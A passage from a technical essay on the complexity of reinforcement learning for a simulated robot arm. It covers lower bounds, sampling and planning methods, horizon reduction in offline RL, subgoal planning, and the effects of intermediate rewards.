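The exponent is the number of values in a query, which has n for the state, n for the next state and m for the action. For the arm, this is 14 + 14 + 7 = 35, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 2³⁵, or about 34 billion.

The proof constructs two problems that an algorithm cannot tell apart if it makes too few queries. In the first, the cost of a state is its first coordinate, and every action leads to a uniformly random state. The proof divides the space of possible queries into cubes of width δ. If the algorithm has queried at most a quarter of them, then at least half of the state cells have an action with at least half of its outcomes unchecked. The second problem differs only inside unchecked cubes, where that action becomes slightly more likely to lead to low-cost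 states and slightly less likely to lead to high-cost ones. The limit on how fast probabilities can change keeps the effect on each step to about δ, but these effects accumulate to change the values by about δ/(1 − γ). The algorithm gets the same answers in both problems and therefore returns the same values. These can be accurate to within ε for both only if δ is no larger than about (1 − γ)ε, and there are (1/δ)^(2n+m) cubes of that width.

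This version of the bound assumes "mixing", meaning that some region of next states keeps a minimum probability whatever the agent does, so the effects of the starting point soon fade. Without mixing, (1 − γ) becomes (1 − γ)². Raising γ from 0.98 to 0.99 then multiplies the arm's bound by 2⁷⁰ instead of 2³⁵. A longer horizon can therefore increase the bound as much as requiring greater accuracy does.

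Regular grids achieve the same exponent, and no other deterministic method can improve on it across the whole class of problems. Chow and Tsitsiklis prove the same rate even when the algorithm only has to keep the average error over the state space below ε, so tolerating large errors in a few places doesn't help.

The theorem is about the hardest problems of a given size, and the arm may not be one of them. It also assumes that the next state is random, with its probability spread smoothly over a region, whereas an arm with precise motors moves almost deterministically. An engineer who knows the equations of motion has far more information than the algorithm in the theorem.

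### Good actions without accurate values

The agent needs to choose good actions, and it can sometimes do so with inaccurate values. In the corridor, the coin-tosser's values were much too low but still led the agent the right way. Chow and Tsitsiklis originally said that their bounds also applied to finding a near-optimal policy, because anyone who had such a policy would automatically know its values to within ε. But someone who has a policy must still calculate its values, which may take many more queries. Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007) acknowledged in *Errata “The Complexity of Dynamic Programming”* that their argument doesn't prove the claim, although they think it is most likely true. The exponent of 35 is therefore a proven limit for computing the arm's values, but it is only conjectured for finding a good way to move the arm.

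Finding a good policy can still be very hard. Even with only one state and no future to consider, the agent must find the highest point of a function of m action coordinates. Rust (1996), in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, notes that the computation this requires grows exponentially in m, even for randomized algorithms.

In *Lower Bound On the Computational Complexity of Discounted Markov Decision Problems*, Chen and Wang (2017) prove that, with finitely many states and actions, finding the policy itself can take a running time of at least the order of |S|²|A| when the algorithm receives the transition probabilities as ordinary tables. Here |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For a table the size of the arm's grid, that is 10³⁵. In their hard cases, only one action in one state leads somewhere good, and the algorithm has to find that entry.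 If the input format lets the algorithm sample transitions immediately, the lower bound falls to the order of |S||A|/ε, or 10²³ for ε = 0.01. These bounds are for arbitrary tables, but neighbouring cells of a real arm's grid behave alike, so an algorithm can often infer one from another.

### What random sampling can and cannot avoid

Random sampling is a natural way to avoid a grid. The average of N random samples has an error that shrinks like 1/√N, however many dimensions the samples come from. Rust's method draws random states from the whole space and calculates values only for those, weighting each one by how likely the agent is to move there. For problems with continuous states but a finite set of actions, the cost is at most of the order of

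d⁴/((1 − γ)⁸ε⁴)

where d is the number of state coordinates. With 14 coordinates, halving ε multiplies this by 16. For a deterministic method on the same problems the factor is 2²⁸, or about 268 million.

The method doesn't remove the curse of dimensionality for an arm with continuous torques, because finding the best action is itself a hard search. Restricting each of the arm's seven joints to 10 torque levels would make the set of actions finite, but every update would require comparing 10⁷ actions, and each additional joint would multiply that number by 10.

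Sampling the states is also difficult. Suppose the arm moves so little in one step that its next state must lie within a particular tenth of the range of each of its 14 coordinates. A randomly drawn state falls in that region with probability 10⁻¹⁴. The sample would need about 10¹⁴ states, as many as the grid had, to include even one plausible next state.

Bray (2022), in *A Comment on “Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality”*, shows that Rust's method avoids the curse of dimensionality only if the problem can be closely approximated by one in which all but around log(d) of the d state variables behave like fresh random noise, unaffected by past states and actions. The angles and speeds of an arm don't behave this way, because each depends heavily on its value a moment earlier.

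### Planning only from the current state

An agent doesn't need a value for every state if it can work out what to do in the state it is in. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, give a planner of this kind. It needs a simulator that returns a reward and a random next state for any state and action. From the current state, the planner tries each action C times, then does the same from every state it reaches, down to a depth of H steps. It averages the results for each action, takes the best action at each point, and works back to the start. The cost is of the order of

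(C|A|)^H

The formula does not include the number of states, and the planner can come within any chosen ε of the optimal return even when that number is infinite. The planner needs only a good estimate of the average value of the states an action might lead to, not an accurate distribution over those states.

The computation required still grows exponentially with H. With just two actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formulas for the theorem's guarantee give H = 101 and a C of nearly nine trillion. Even if the arm's simulator were perfectly predictable, so that C = 1 was enough, there would be 10⁷ actions to try at each step and 10²¹ sequences of three steps.

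Kearns and colleagues also prove that no planner with only a simulator can avoid needing a number of calls that grows exponentially with H. In a tree where the agent goes left or right at each of H steps, and only one of the 2^H end points gives a reward, nothing along the way indicates where the reward is. The planner therefore needs at least on the order of 2^H simulator calls to find it. To guarantee an ε of 0.1, H must be about 22 for γ = 0.9, which gives roughly four million end points. For γ = 0.99, H must be about 229, which gives more than 10⁶⁸.

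### Smoothness and hidden structure

Worst cases like these rely on useful information being hidden in places that look like everywhere else. In a smoother problem, experience in one place reveals more about its surroundings. Maran, Metelli and colleagues (2024), in *Projection by Convolution*, calculate how many simulator samples an agent needs to find a policy within ε of the best. If d is the combined number of state and action coordinates, the number of samples grows as

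(1/ε)^(2 + d/(ν+1))

apart from logarithmic factors. Here ν measures smoothness, roughly how many times one can differentiate the functions that the Bellman update produces. No algorithm can improve on this rate for the whole class. The arm has d = 21:

| Smoothness ν | Growth in samples | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Lipschitz only) | (1/ε)²³ | 8.4 million times as many |
| 2 | (1/ε)⁹ | 512 times as many |
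| 6 | (1/ε)⁵ | 32 times as many |
| Approaching infinity | (1/ε)² | 4 times as many |

The lower rows look encouraging for an arm that swings freely, because its motion is very smooth. But most useful work with an arm involves touching things, and the arm's speed changes abruptly when it hits a solid object.

Many worlds also have fewer real dimensions than they appear to. An Atari screen contains 100,800 numbers (210 × 160 pixels in three colours), but a few quantities, such as the positions of the objects, determine nearly all of them. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Neural Policy Mirror Descent for Policy Optimization*, prove that a method using convolutional neural networks, which suit images, can exploit this. With a finite set of actions and Lipschitz-continuous rewards and transitions, the samples it needs grow as (1/ε)^(d+2), where d is the number of underlying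 dimensions, so the exponent doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

This helps a robot that sees its arm through a camera, because its problem then has about 14 dimensions instead of 100,800. But it doesn't reduce those 14, and Xu and colleagues' bound also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ) raised to the power 4d + 10, which is 10⁶⁶ for d = 14 and γ = 0.9. The result therefore explains why images need not be much harder to learn from than the scenes they show, but it is far from predicting how quickly real agents learn.

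*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes another useful structure, in which each part of the state depends on only a few others. If the seven joints were independent and each had its own reward, seven tables of 100 states and 10 actions would be enough, with 7,000 entries in total instead of 10²¹. But the joints of an arm are not independent, because moving the shoulder moves everything attached to it, and the position of the hand depends on every angle.

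### How working agents keep the search small

Agents that control simulated robots need good value estimates only in the states they visit or consider visiting. An arm that repeatedly moves from a resting position to a shelf passes through a tiny part of its 14-dimensional state space. The Chow–Tsitsiklis bound, by contrast, applies to an algorithm that must do well across the entire space.

A policy network outputs the seven torques directly, so it doesn't need to compare 10⁷ combinations. It can also help a planner that samples actions. Suppose an action is good enough only if each torque falls in the right tenth of its range. A random action then succeeds once in 10 million tries on average. If the policy can narrow each torque to the right fifth of its range, one sample in 2⁷, or 128, succeeds. For a sequence of three actions, the chance improves from one in 10²¹ to about one in two million.

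A learned value estimate lets the agent plan fewer steps ahead. Kearns and colleagues point out that their planner can use such an estimate instead of zeros at the ends of its tree. In the tree with one rewarded end point, an agent with accurate values would know which way to go at every fork and could find the reward with H comparisons. TD-MPC2 uses both shortcuts.

Neither shortcut is guaranteed to work on every problem. The agent has to learn the policy and the values first, and they may be poor in situations unlike its training. If the arm is knocked into an unfamiliar position, the policy may propose only bad actions, and the planner may then have no good ones to choose from.

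### Direct and amortised optimisation

These agents do some of their computation before a decision and some during it. The forum post *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* summarises AI researcher Beren Millidge's distinction between direct and amortised optimisers. A direct optimiser searches for the best-scoring action each time a situation arises. An amortised optimiser learns a function from data and applies it to each new situation. It is called "amortised" because it spreads the heavy computation of learning over many later decisions. Tree search is direct and a model-free policy is amortised, while MuZero and TD-MPC2 combine the two.

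A direct optimiser gets better with more time to search, so a chess program can in principle play extremely well knowing only the rules. An amortised optimiser needs many examples, but afterwards it decides quickly. How it behaves in unfamiliar situations depends on how well the learned function generalizes.

Millidge argues that direct optimisation works well in narrow, predictable worlds such as board games, but poorly in worlds that are continuous, uncertain and only partly visible. Millidge also suggests that these limits "seem complexity theoretic", so better algorithms won't remove them.

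The bounds only partly support that stronger claim. Exponential growth in H limits any planner that has only a simulator. But the Chow–Tsitsiklis bound limits learners just as much as planners, since a network required to give accurate values for every smooth problem would need the same information. Amortised methods do well in practice because real problems have structure and the agent's experience comes mostly from the states that matter to it. Better algorithms for direct search can exploit the same structure.

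One commenter on the post objects that humans are good at direct optimisation when they want to be, and that MuZero shows how to build a direct optimiser out of learned parts. MuZero's results support a weaker version of Millidge's claim. With more search, its play in Go kept improving, whereas its Atari scores soon levelled off.

Another commenter points out that a system could learn a search algorithm from data, so a network trained to give answers directly may still search internally. We can tell whether an algorithm searches if we know how it works, but we can't tell from an agent's training alone.

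In reply to the first objection, the post's author says that people may simplify a rich problem until they can optimise it directly. To do that, they need some way of deciding what to leave out.

### What a goal lets an agent ignore

A goal can help with that decision, but it doesn't change the bounds. In the tree with one rewarded end point, a planner told to "find the reward" still has just as many places to search. A full list of turns ("left, right, right, left" and so on) would solve the problem, because it contains the missing information.

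Suppose the arm is at a table with 20 cups, and the position of each cup takes three numbers. The state now has 74 numbers, and the exponent in the Chow–Tsitsiklis bound rises from 35 to 155. If the goal is to lift the red cup and the other cups are out of the way, the agent can ignore 57 of those numbers. The exponent then falls to 41, which makes the problem much smaller but still far too large for a grid.

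Describing the goal as a hand position can simplify planning more, if a separate controller can move the hand in any direction on request. The planner then needs only three numbers for the hand's position and three for the direction, and the exponent falls to 9. Planning through intermediate hand positions can divide up the work, but somebody still has to design or train the controller, which has to deal with all 14 of the arm's numbers.

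In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) define a state relative to a goal. A hungry person sorts objects by whether they are edible, while a cold one may sort the same objects by whether they burn. Formally, they treat an experience as a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a preference between probability distributions over experiences. All the distributions that are equally good for the goal form one "telic state" (from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose). In their example of the walk to the park, all the routes form one telic state if the walker only wants to get there, but not if the walker also wants coffee.

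The 2023 paper applies the idea to rats that sniffed an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. One odour meant that the liquid was in the left well, another that it was in the right, and a third that either would do. In each block of trials, one well gave a larger amount or a shorter wait than the other, and the rats had to discover which. Amir and colleagues assumed that a rat's goal was a weighted sum:

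g = β₁(large − small amounts) + β₂(short − long waits) + β₃(right − left pokes)

The weights were chosen to best fit each rat's behaviour. Compared with simulated rats that chose at random, the real rats had significantly larger weights on amount and waiting time, but not on side. For a rat with no weight on side, histories that differ only in left and right pokes belong to the same telic state.

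This shows how to infer from behaviour which differences an animal cares about, but not that the rats stored such states in their brains or that grouping experiences this way helped them learn. The formula could equally well be a reward function that gives β₁ for each large amount, β₂ for each short wait, and so on. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that standard reinforcement learning is a special case of their framework, in which the goal is to maximise a count of rewarding observations.

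Grouping equally desirable outcomes does not necessarily simplify the agent's decision. A hand 10 centimetres to the left of a cup may be as well placed as one 10 centimetres to the right, but the two have to move in opposite directions. An agent that merged these positions could not choose the right direction. In the 2023 framework, the policy still takes the whole history of observations and actions as its input. A goal can therefore make success very simple to describe while the agent still needs a large state to achieve it.

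### Whether reward can narrow the state too

For one fixed task, reward can narrow what the agent tracks in the same way. If the agent earns a reward only for lifting the red cup, the positions of cups that are out of the way never affect its return. A value-equivalent model may then leave them out, and a network trained to predict value doesn't need to keep them. The agent ends up ignoring the same 57 numbers without any description of a red cup.

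An agent that learns from reward alone still has to find out which parts of its input to ignore. Suppose it can already lift any of 20 cups, but knows only that lifting one of them brings a reward. If it tries them in random order without repeating any, it needs 10.5 attempts on average. If the task is to put one particular cup on top of another, there are 380 possible pairs, and it needs about 190 attempts. An agent that understands "put the red cup on the blue one" can ignore the other 18 cups from the start, provided they are out of the way. It must have learned earlier which objects the words refer to, but it can reuse that knowledge for all 380 tasks.

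A goal description helps because of the information it contains, which the agent could also get in other ways. A reward function that the agent can read, such as "1 if the red cup is on the blue cup, otherwise 0", identifies the relevant cups just as well. If changing "red" to "green" immediately redirects the agent, that reward function is itself an explicit goal representation. A task vector could also select the right features for tasks the agent has trained on. A bare number after each step doesn't identify the relevant features in advance.

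An agent that stops tracking the green cup while working on a red-cup task will have trouble if a later task involves the green one. An agent with an explicit goal can keep a detailed model of the whole table and use only the part relevant to each decision. It can still choose the wrong part, for example by ignoring a cup that turns out to be in the way.

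## Errors that build up over long tasks

An agent that tracks the right cups still has to judge whether a move brings it closer to a result that may be a thousand steps away. It uses its value function to judge this, but the usual way of learning a value function becomes less reliable as the number of steps grows.

### Learning each value from the next one

Averaging the returns that followed each visit to a room can miss what the data contain. Suppose one recorded run goes from room 1 to room 3 and stops there, and another goes from room 3 to room 6. No run connects room 1 to the reward, so its average is 0. Temporal-difference (TD) learning can combine the two runs, because it moves each estimate towards the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

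v(s) ← v(s) + α·(r + γ·v(s′) − v(s))

The learning rate α, for example 0.1, sets the size of each correction. The difference in brackets is the TD error.

Errors can build up because the targets are partly estimates. Suppose every estimate in the corridor settles 0.05 above its target, with γ = 0.9. Room 5 is then estimated at 1.05 instead of 1. This raises room 4's target from 0.9 to 0.945 and its estimate to 0.995. Room 1 ends up at 0.861 instead of 0.656, an error of 0.205, although no estimate is more than 0.05 from its target. In a much longer corridor, the error would approach 0.05/(1 − γ), which is 0.5. With γ = 0.999, a common choice for tasks of about a thousand steps, the limit is a thousand times the error added at each step.

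Agents that look for the best action tend to overestimate its value, and these errors build up, whereas errors in random directions would partly cancel out. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The larger estimate is then 0.55 on average. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) describes how repeated updates can pass on and amplify such overestimates.

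One remedy is a multi-step return, which adds up n recorded rewards before using an estimate. It has the same form as the score in h-step lookahead, except that the rewards there are simulated. The reward reaches a distant state through fewer estimates. With γ = 0.999 and n = 50, the limit on the accumulated error falls from 1,000 times the individual error to about 20 times.

### The combination lock

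In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors accumulate this way, using a task whose correct values they knew. The task, a combination lock, has H states in a fixed order and two actions in each state. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the final state, so the correct value of a state is minus the number of steps left.

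The experiment compared two versions of DQN, a method that trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action. One version used one-step updates and the other used 64-step returns. The locks had between 256 and 4,096 states. As the locks got longer, the one-step version's success rate fell faster. Both versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version's value estimates were much further from the correct values, and its errors grew with distance from the end of the lock.

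The values can therefore be wrong even when the TD error is low. If every update in the longest lock missed its target by 0.1 in the same direction, the one-step estimate for the first state would be off by about 410, and the 64-step estimate by about 6. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates did little to help the one-step version.

The test favoured multi-step returns in one respect, because the 64-step version learned from runs in which the 64 actions were either all correct or all wrong. Real recordings mix good and bad actions, so a multi-step return can penalise a good first action for a later mistake.

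### Four robot tasks and a billion recorded steps

Park and colleagues then used four simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot arm must move eight cubes to given positions. In two others, the arm presses buttons to solve a puzzle called Lights Out, with 20 buttons in one version and 24 in the other. In the last, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze.

The agents learned offline, from fixed recordings, without trying anything themselves. The largest datasets had a billion steps, a thousand times the usual size, and showed robots moving random cubes, pressing random buttons and walking to random places. Park and colleagues gave the agents exact measurements instead of camera images to test their decisions rather than their vision.

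None of the four standard methods tested solved every task. Even with a billion steps of data, all four scored zero on the eight-cube task, and none solved more than 19% of trials on the 20-button puzzle or 16% on the 24-button one. CRL, which doesn't use TD learning, did well in the maze, scoring 76% at 100 million steps.

Small network size doesn't seem to explain these results. Park and colleagues enlarged the networks of SAC+BC, a standard method that combines value learning with imitation, by up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters. This helped on some tasks, but the eight-cube task remained unsolved. Training five times longer improved performance in the maze but made little difference on the other three tasks. The recordings seem adequate, because on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, the standard methods generally improved with more data.

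### Shortening the value calculation and the policy's problem

With 100 million steps of data, multi-step returns raised SAC+BC's score from 19% to 71% on the 20-button puzzle and from 36% to 91% in the maze. They don't need subgoals, which are intermediate outcomes for the agent to aim at. But the score stayed at zero on the task with eight cubes.

A policy can struggle with a long task even when its value estimates are perfect, because it still has to learn which joint movements to make now for every possible final arrangement of the cubes. Park and colleagues therefore also tested agents with a two-part policy. A high-level policy looks at the current state and the final goal and picks a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead. A low-level policy then picks an action to reach that subgoal, so it never has to account for the final arrangement.

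*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) helps explain why this works. A distant result often reveals little about the next action. For example, an arm can place three objects in any of six orders and end with the same arrangement, so the arrangement doesn't show which object to pick up first. Zhou and colleagues trained policies on recorded outcomes at various distances, then tested them all with ideal subgoals the same short distance ahead. Policies trained by imitation did much worse if their training goals had been distant. Their networks had become less sensitive to the goal in general. Policies trained by reinforcement learning were less affected.

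In Park and colleagues' tests, only agents with a two-part policy scored above zero on the eight cubes. The table gives percentage success rates with 100 million steps of data. "Imitation" copies recorded actions without learning values. HIQL learns values one step at a time but has a two-part policy.

| Method | Multi-step values | Subgoals | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
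| Imitation | No values | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Imitation with subgoals | No values | Yes | 26 | 6 | 4 | 27 |
| SAC+BC | No | No | 0 | 19 | 14 | 36 |
| Multi-step SAC+BC | Yes | No | 0 | 71 | 21 | 91 |
| HIQL | No | Yes | 8 | 9 | 9 | 76 |
| SHARSA | Yes | Yes | 36 | 96 | 64 | 53 |
| Double SHARSA | Yes | Yes | 22 | 94 | 72 | 68 |

The two remedies help with different tasks. Subgoals alone barely helped with the puzzles, and the best agent in the maze had no subgoals.

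### How SHARSA works

SHARSA, the method that Park and colleagues propose, combines both remedies. It trains on short recorded segments, each paired with a final goal, in four steps:

1. The high-level policy learns to predict the state at the end of the segment from the state at its start and the final goal. It can produce many different predictions, because the recordings often continue in different ways from similar situations.
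2. The low-level policy learns to predict the first action of the segment from its starting state and its end state.
3. A high-level value function learns how good each subgoal is for reaching the final goal. Its target is the reward collected during the segment plus the discounted value of the state at the end.
4. A second value function learns the value of each state from the subgoals that the recorded robot actually reached. It doesn't take the best-looking subgoal, so this step avoids the upward bias described earlier.

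To act, SHARSA samples 32 subgoals from the high-level policy and keeps the one with the highest value. The low-level policy then chooses an action for that subgoal. SHARSA repeats this at every step, so it can change its subgoal at any time. Double SHARSA also samples 32 actions and uses another value function to choose among them.

The subgoal meets all three tests for an explicit goal representation. It is a separate variable, the low-level policy uses it to choose actions, and changing it redirects the robot without further training, at least within the range the policy has learned.

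SHARSA and Double SHARSA were the only methods with non-trivial results on all four tasks, but neither mastered them all. With a billion steps, SHARSA solved 96% of trials on the 20-button puzzle and 71% on the 24-button one. It scored only 21% on the eight-cube task, less than with a tenth of the data. That score came almost entirely from one of the five test arrangements, where SHARSA succeeded 99% of the time. It succeeded at most 6% of the time on each of the others. Imitation with subgoals scored 27% on the same task, so SHARSA's learned values gave it no advantage there.

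SHARSA also needs a lot of data. With only a million recorded steps, it scored zero on the cubes and both puzzles, while plain SAC+BC scored 17% on the smaller puzzle.

### Every agent already had a final goal

The robot experiments compare agents with and without subgoals, but every agent received the final goal as an input, so the experiments don't test the effect of having a goal. In the two-part policies, only the high-level part used the final goal directly, and the low-level part saw just the subgoal. Park and colleagues didn't test an agent trained from reward alone to build one fixed arrangement of eight cubes, which might do better or worse than these agents.

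The combination lock is more relevant to such an agent because it has one fixed reward and no goal input. Multi-step returns greatly reduced the errors there. Accumulating errors are therefore a reason to shorten the chain of estimates, which doesn't necessarily require explicit goals.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to agents that collect their own experience. These agents can discover that they have overestimated an action by trying it, whereas offline agents can only keep learning from the same recordings.

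### Whether short segments lose information

In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) argue that learning from short segments can make good and bad policies impossible to tell apart, even with unlimited data. In their simplest example, an agent chooses left or right and then goes through the same long series of steps either way. At the end, it earns 1 if it chose left and 0 if it chose right. A learner that sees only segments from the middle of the series cannot learn that left is better.

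In another example, a greedy action earns 1 at every step but triggers a large penalty after the segment ends. If the segment has 51 steps and the penalty is 100, acting greedily gives a true total of −49, while a patient agent would get 0. A learner that counts only the rewards in the segment still chooses the greedy action, because those rewards add up to 51. The remaining example combines short segments with a state description that omits the difference between two paths.

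Nidadala and Guthi call a problem "H-sufficient" if any policy that produces the same observable segments of length H as the best policy also earns the same total reward.

The examples are correct but are a weak objection to SHARSA. Its training segments can include the first choice, and its targets add an estimated value at the end of each segment, so later rewards and penalties can affect the value estimates of earlier states. Short segments are also not harmful in themselves. One-step TD learning uses the shortest possible segments and can still find the best policy in a small decision process if the state is complete and the data cover every action.

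The more serious problem for SHARSA is poor behaviour within a segment. If a robot arm in the data picks up the right cube but drops it 20 steps later, a 50-step return undervalues picking it up. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their multi-step methods assume nearly optimal behaviour over short stretches, and say that Double SHARSA partly relaxes this assumption.

### Later methods without a subgoal policy

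Later work shows that an agent can make progress on the eight cubes without choosing subgoals. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents MAC, which learns to predict the result of ten actions at a time. It can therefore simulate 100 steps with ten predictions instead of 100, so the model's errors have fewer chances to build up. Its policy proposes sequences of ten actions similar to those in the recordings, and MAC picks the one with the highest estimated value. Each sequence specifies actions rather than an outcome to reach, although MAC still receives the final goal.

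With 100 million steps of data, MAC solved 30% of trials with eight cubes and 99% on the 20-button puzzle. The paper compares the 30% with 19% for SHARSA, which matches the score Park, Frans and colleagues reported after a million training updates. After five million updates on the same amount of data, SHARSA reached 36%, so MAC's result doesn't show that it is better than SHARSA. MAC also scored zero in the maze, probably because a walking robot's contact with the ground makes its movement hard to predict.

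*Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) also works with sequences of actions. Its method estimates values for long sequences but lets the policy choose shorter ones, which are easier to learn. The highest score in the paper's comparison on the eight-cube task was 34%, with a billion steps of data.

Park and colleagues asked for a simple way to go beyond two levels. Jeon and Lee propose DCRL, which does this for values. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal and each action has a predictable result, the value of a state is γ raised to the number of steps left. The value of a whole route is then the product of the values of its two parts. With γ = 0.9, a three-step part and a four-step part give 0.9³ × 0.9⁴ = 0.9⁷, or about 0.478.

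DCRL repeatedly splits a recorded segment in half until it reaches single steps, whose values are known. It then learns the values of short pieces before those of the longer pieces that contain them. For a segment of 1,024 steps, this takes ten rounds of combining, whereas one-step TD learning needs a chain of 1,023 estimates. A separate part of the training joins pieces from different recordings to find shorter routes. DCRL uses the midpoints only during training and doesn't choose subgoals when it acts.

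Jeon and Lee repeated the combination-lock test with 256 to 2,048 states. DCRL's errors stayed nearly constant as the lock got longer, while those of ordinary multi-step TD learning grew quickly. In the humanoid maze, DCRL succeeded in 93% of trials, but in only 18% when it learned long pieces before short ones.

Across five long tasks, DCRL averaged 64% and SHARSA 55%. But SHARSA did much better on the cube tasks, scoring 74% to DCRL's 37% with four cubes and 15% to 5% with eight. The cube tasks take fewer steps than the maze, where DCRL did best, so Jeon and Lee conclude that length alone doesn't explain why the cube tasks are hard. DCRL also depends on actions having predictable results, because when chance is involved, the average value of a whole route generally doesn't equal the product of the average values of its parts.

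## Planning through subgoals

SHARSA picks one subgoal at a time from candidates based on its recordings. An agent can also plan a whole chain of subgoals before it moves, which can make a long search much shorter. Suppose an agent has two actions and its goal is 20 steps away. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 actions. If the agent knows three subgoals that divide the path into four stretches of five steps, it can search each stretch separately. Each search covers 2⁵ = 32 sequences, so the agent has to check at most 4 × 32 = 128.

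The saving depends on what the agent already knows. If it knows only that the right subgoals are among 100 candidates, it can try the 32 sequences from the start and from each candidate, or 3,232 in total. Without any candidates, it has to do the full search. A wrong subgoal can be worse than none. In the hospital corridor, a robot going from room 3 to room 6 takes seven steps instead of three if it has to visit room 1 first. If the subgoal is a place the robot can't leave, the robot never reaches its goal.

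### Choosing subgoals the agent can reach

Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, in *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2019), built a planner that finds its own subgoals when the goal is a picture. The method, called LEAP, trains three parts:

- A policy takes the current image and a goal image and picks movements. It works well only for nearby goals.
- A value function V(s, g, t) predicts how close the policy will get to goal g if it starts from s and tries for t steps. A value of 0 means that it arrives.
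- An autoencoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers and turns such lists back into images. It also learns which lists are likely to correspond to realistic images.

In the tests with images, LEAP then planned as follows:

1. It proposes three subgoals as compressed lists and turns them into images.
2. It uses V to predict how far the policy will miss on each of the four legs, from the current position to the first subgoal and so on to the final goal.
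3. It scores the plan by the largest miss, adds a penalty for unlikely lists, and refines its proposals towards the best scores.
4. It gives the first subgoal to the policy for 25 steps, then plans again with one subgoal fewer.

LEAP scores a plan by its largest miss because a plan fails if any one leg is impossible. Suppose one plan would miss by 6 centimetres on its last leg and by nothing on the others, while another would miss by 2 centimetres on each of its four legs. The first plan has the lower total, 6 centimetres against 8, but LEAP would choose the second because its largest miss is only 2 centimetres. Nasiriany and colleagues found that using the largest miss worked better than adding up the misses.

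In one test, the agent had to get out of a U-shaped wall to reach a point just below it, so it first had to move away from its goal. In another, a simulated robot arm had to push a puck to a target and then move its hand somewhere else. LEAP did better on both tasks than two model-free goal-reaching methods, HER and RIG, and a model-based planner, PETS, which received exact measurements instead of images. After 400,000 steps of experience, LEAP left the puck less than 10 centimetres from its target. The next best method, a similar policy trained for the full 100 steps of the task, needed five times as much experience. LEAP's short-range policy did poorly without the planner, so LEAP's success depended on the subgoals.

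In the last test, a simulated four-legged robot had up to 600 steps to walk around a long wall. LEAP used 11 subgoals and was the only method that reached the goal. With HIRO, which also sets subgoals but learns to choose them by trial and error instead of planning them, the robot never tried to go around the wall. Nasiriany and colleagues picked starting positions and goals to defeat a direct approach, so these results don't show how much subgoals help on an average task.

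The autoencoder was essential. When the planner searched over raw pixels instead, it chose meaningless images that the value function scored highly. A search for high scores also finds inputs that the value function overrates, and such errors are likely for images unlike any in training.

### Matching the goal picture directly

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes a different method, also called LEAP, which plans with a learned world model. The planner compresses the goal picture and looks for actions whose predicted result has a similar compressed form. When it scored actions only on this similarity, it succeeded in 91% of trials on average across four simulated tasks, including pushing a block and moving a cube. Adding a second score, based on errors in the predicted final state, raised the average to 96.5%, or 11 more successes in 200 trials (50 per task).

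A planner that can look far enough ahead can choose its moves by how closely the predicted result matches an image of the goal. But when an agent has to get out of a U-shaped wall, the right first moves can take it further from the goal. A planner with a short lookahead would need subgoals or a learned value function to choose those moves.

### Rewarding the agent for subgoals

A designer can also reward the agent for reaching each subgoal. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, worked out how much this reduces the computation needed for value iteration, which recalculates every state's value in repeated passes. All values start at 0, and each pass carries a reward's effect back one step. If only the goal gives a reward, the number of passes needed equals the number of steps from start to goal. If every subgoal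 on the route also gives one, the effects spread at the same time, and the number of passes falls to the length of the longest gap. In a small maze with the goal eight steps away, two subgoals reduced the passes from eight to three.

This calculation assumes that actions have predictable results, that the agent can reach each subgoal only once per episode, and that every route passes through the same subgoals in the same order. If different routes have different subgoals, the agent may not take the shortest route. Suppose the goal and every subgoal give a reward of 1, with γ = 0.9. A six-step route with a subgoal at step 3 is worth 0.9² + 0.9⁵ = 1.40. An eight-step route with subgoals at steps 2, 4 and 6 is worth 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁷ = 2.70, so the agent takes the longer route.

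Rewarding a subgoal is riskier when the agent can reach it repeatedly. In one of Zhai and colleagues' examples, the goal gives a reward of 10, but an intermediate state gives 100 on every step the agent stays there. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 1,000, so the agent never goes to the goal.

They also trained an agent to play a small version of Pac-Man, with a reward of 10 for winning and −10 for losing. The table shows the percentage of test games it won with different extra rewards.

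| Extra reward | After 1,000 training games | After 2,500 training games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 96.0 |
| 1 per food pellet | 78.0 | 98.4 |
| 10 per food pellet | 93.6 | 97.9 |
| 1 per food pellet and 1 per move survived | 2.5 | 12.9 |

The pellet rewards mainly saved time, since the agent without them almost caught up. With the survival reward, the agent learned to dodge the ghost instead of eating pellets, and the ghost eventually caught it.

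### When intermediate rewards do no harm

The corridor robot can have the same problem. Suppose it gets a bonus of 0.5 every time it enters room 4. Starting in room 3, it earns 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31 by going straight to room 6, but 0.5/(1 − 0.81) = 2.63 by moving back and forth between rooms 3 and 4 forever. A bonus below 0.19 would be safe, but the designer has to know the values to calculate that limit.

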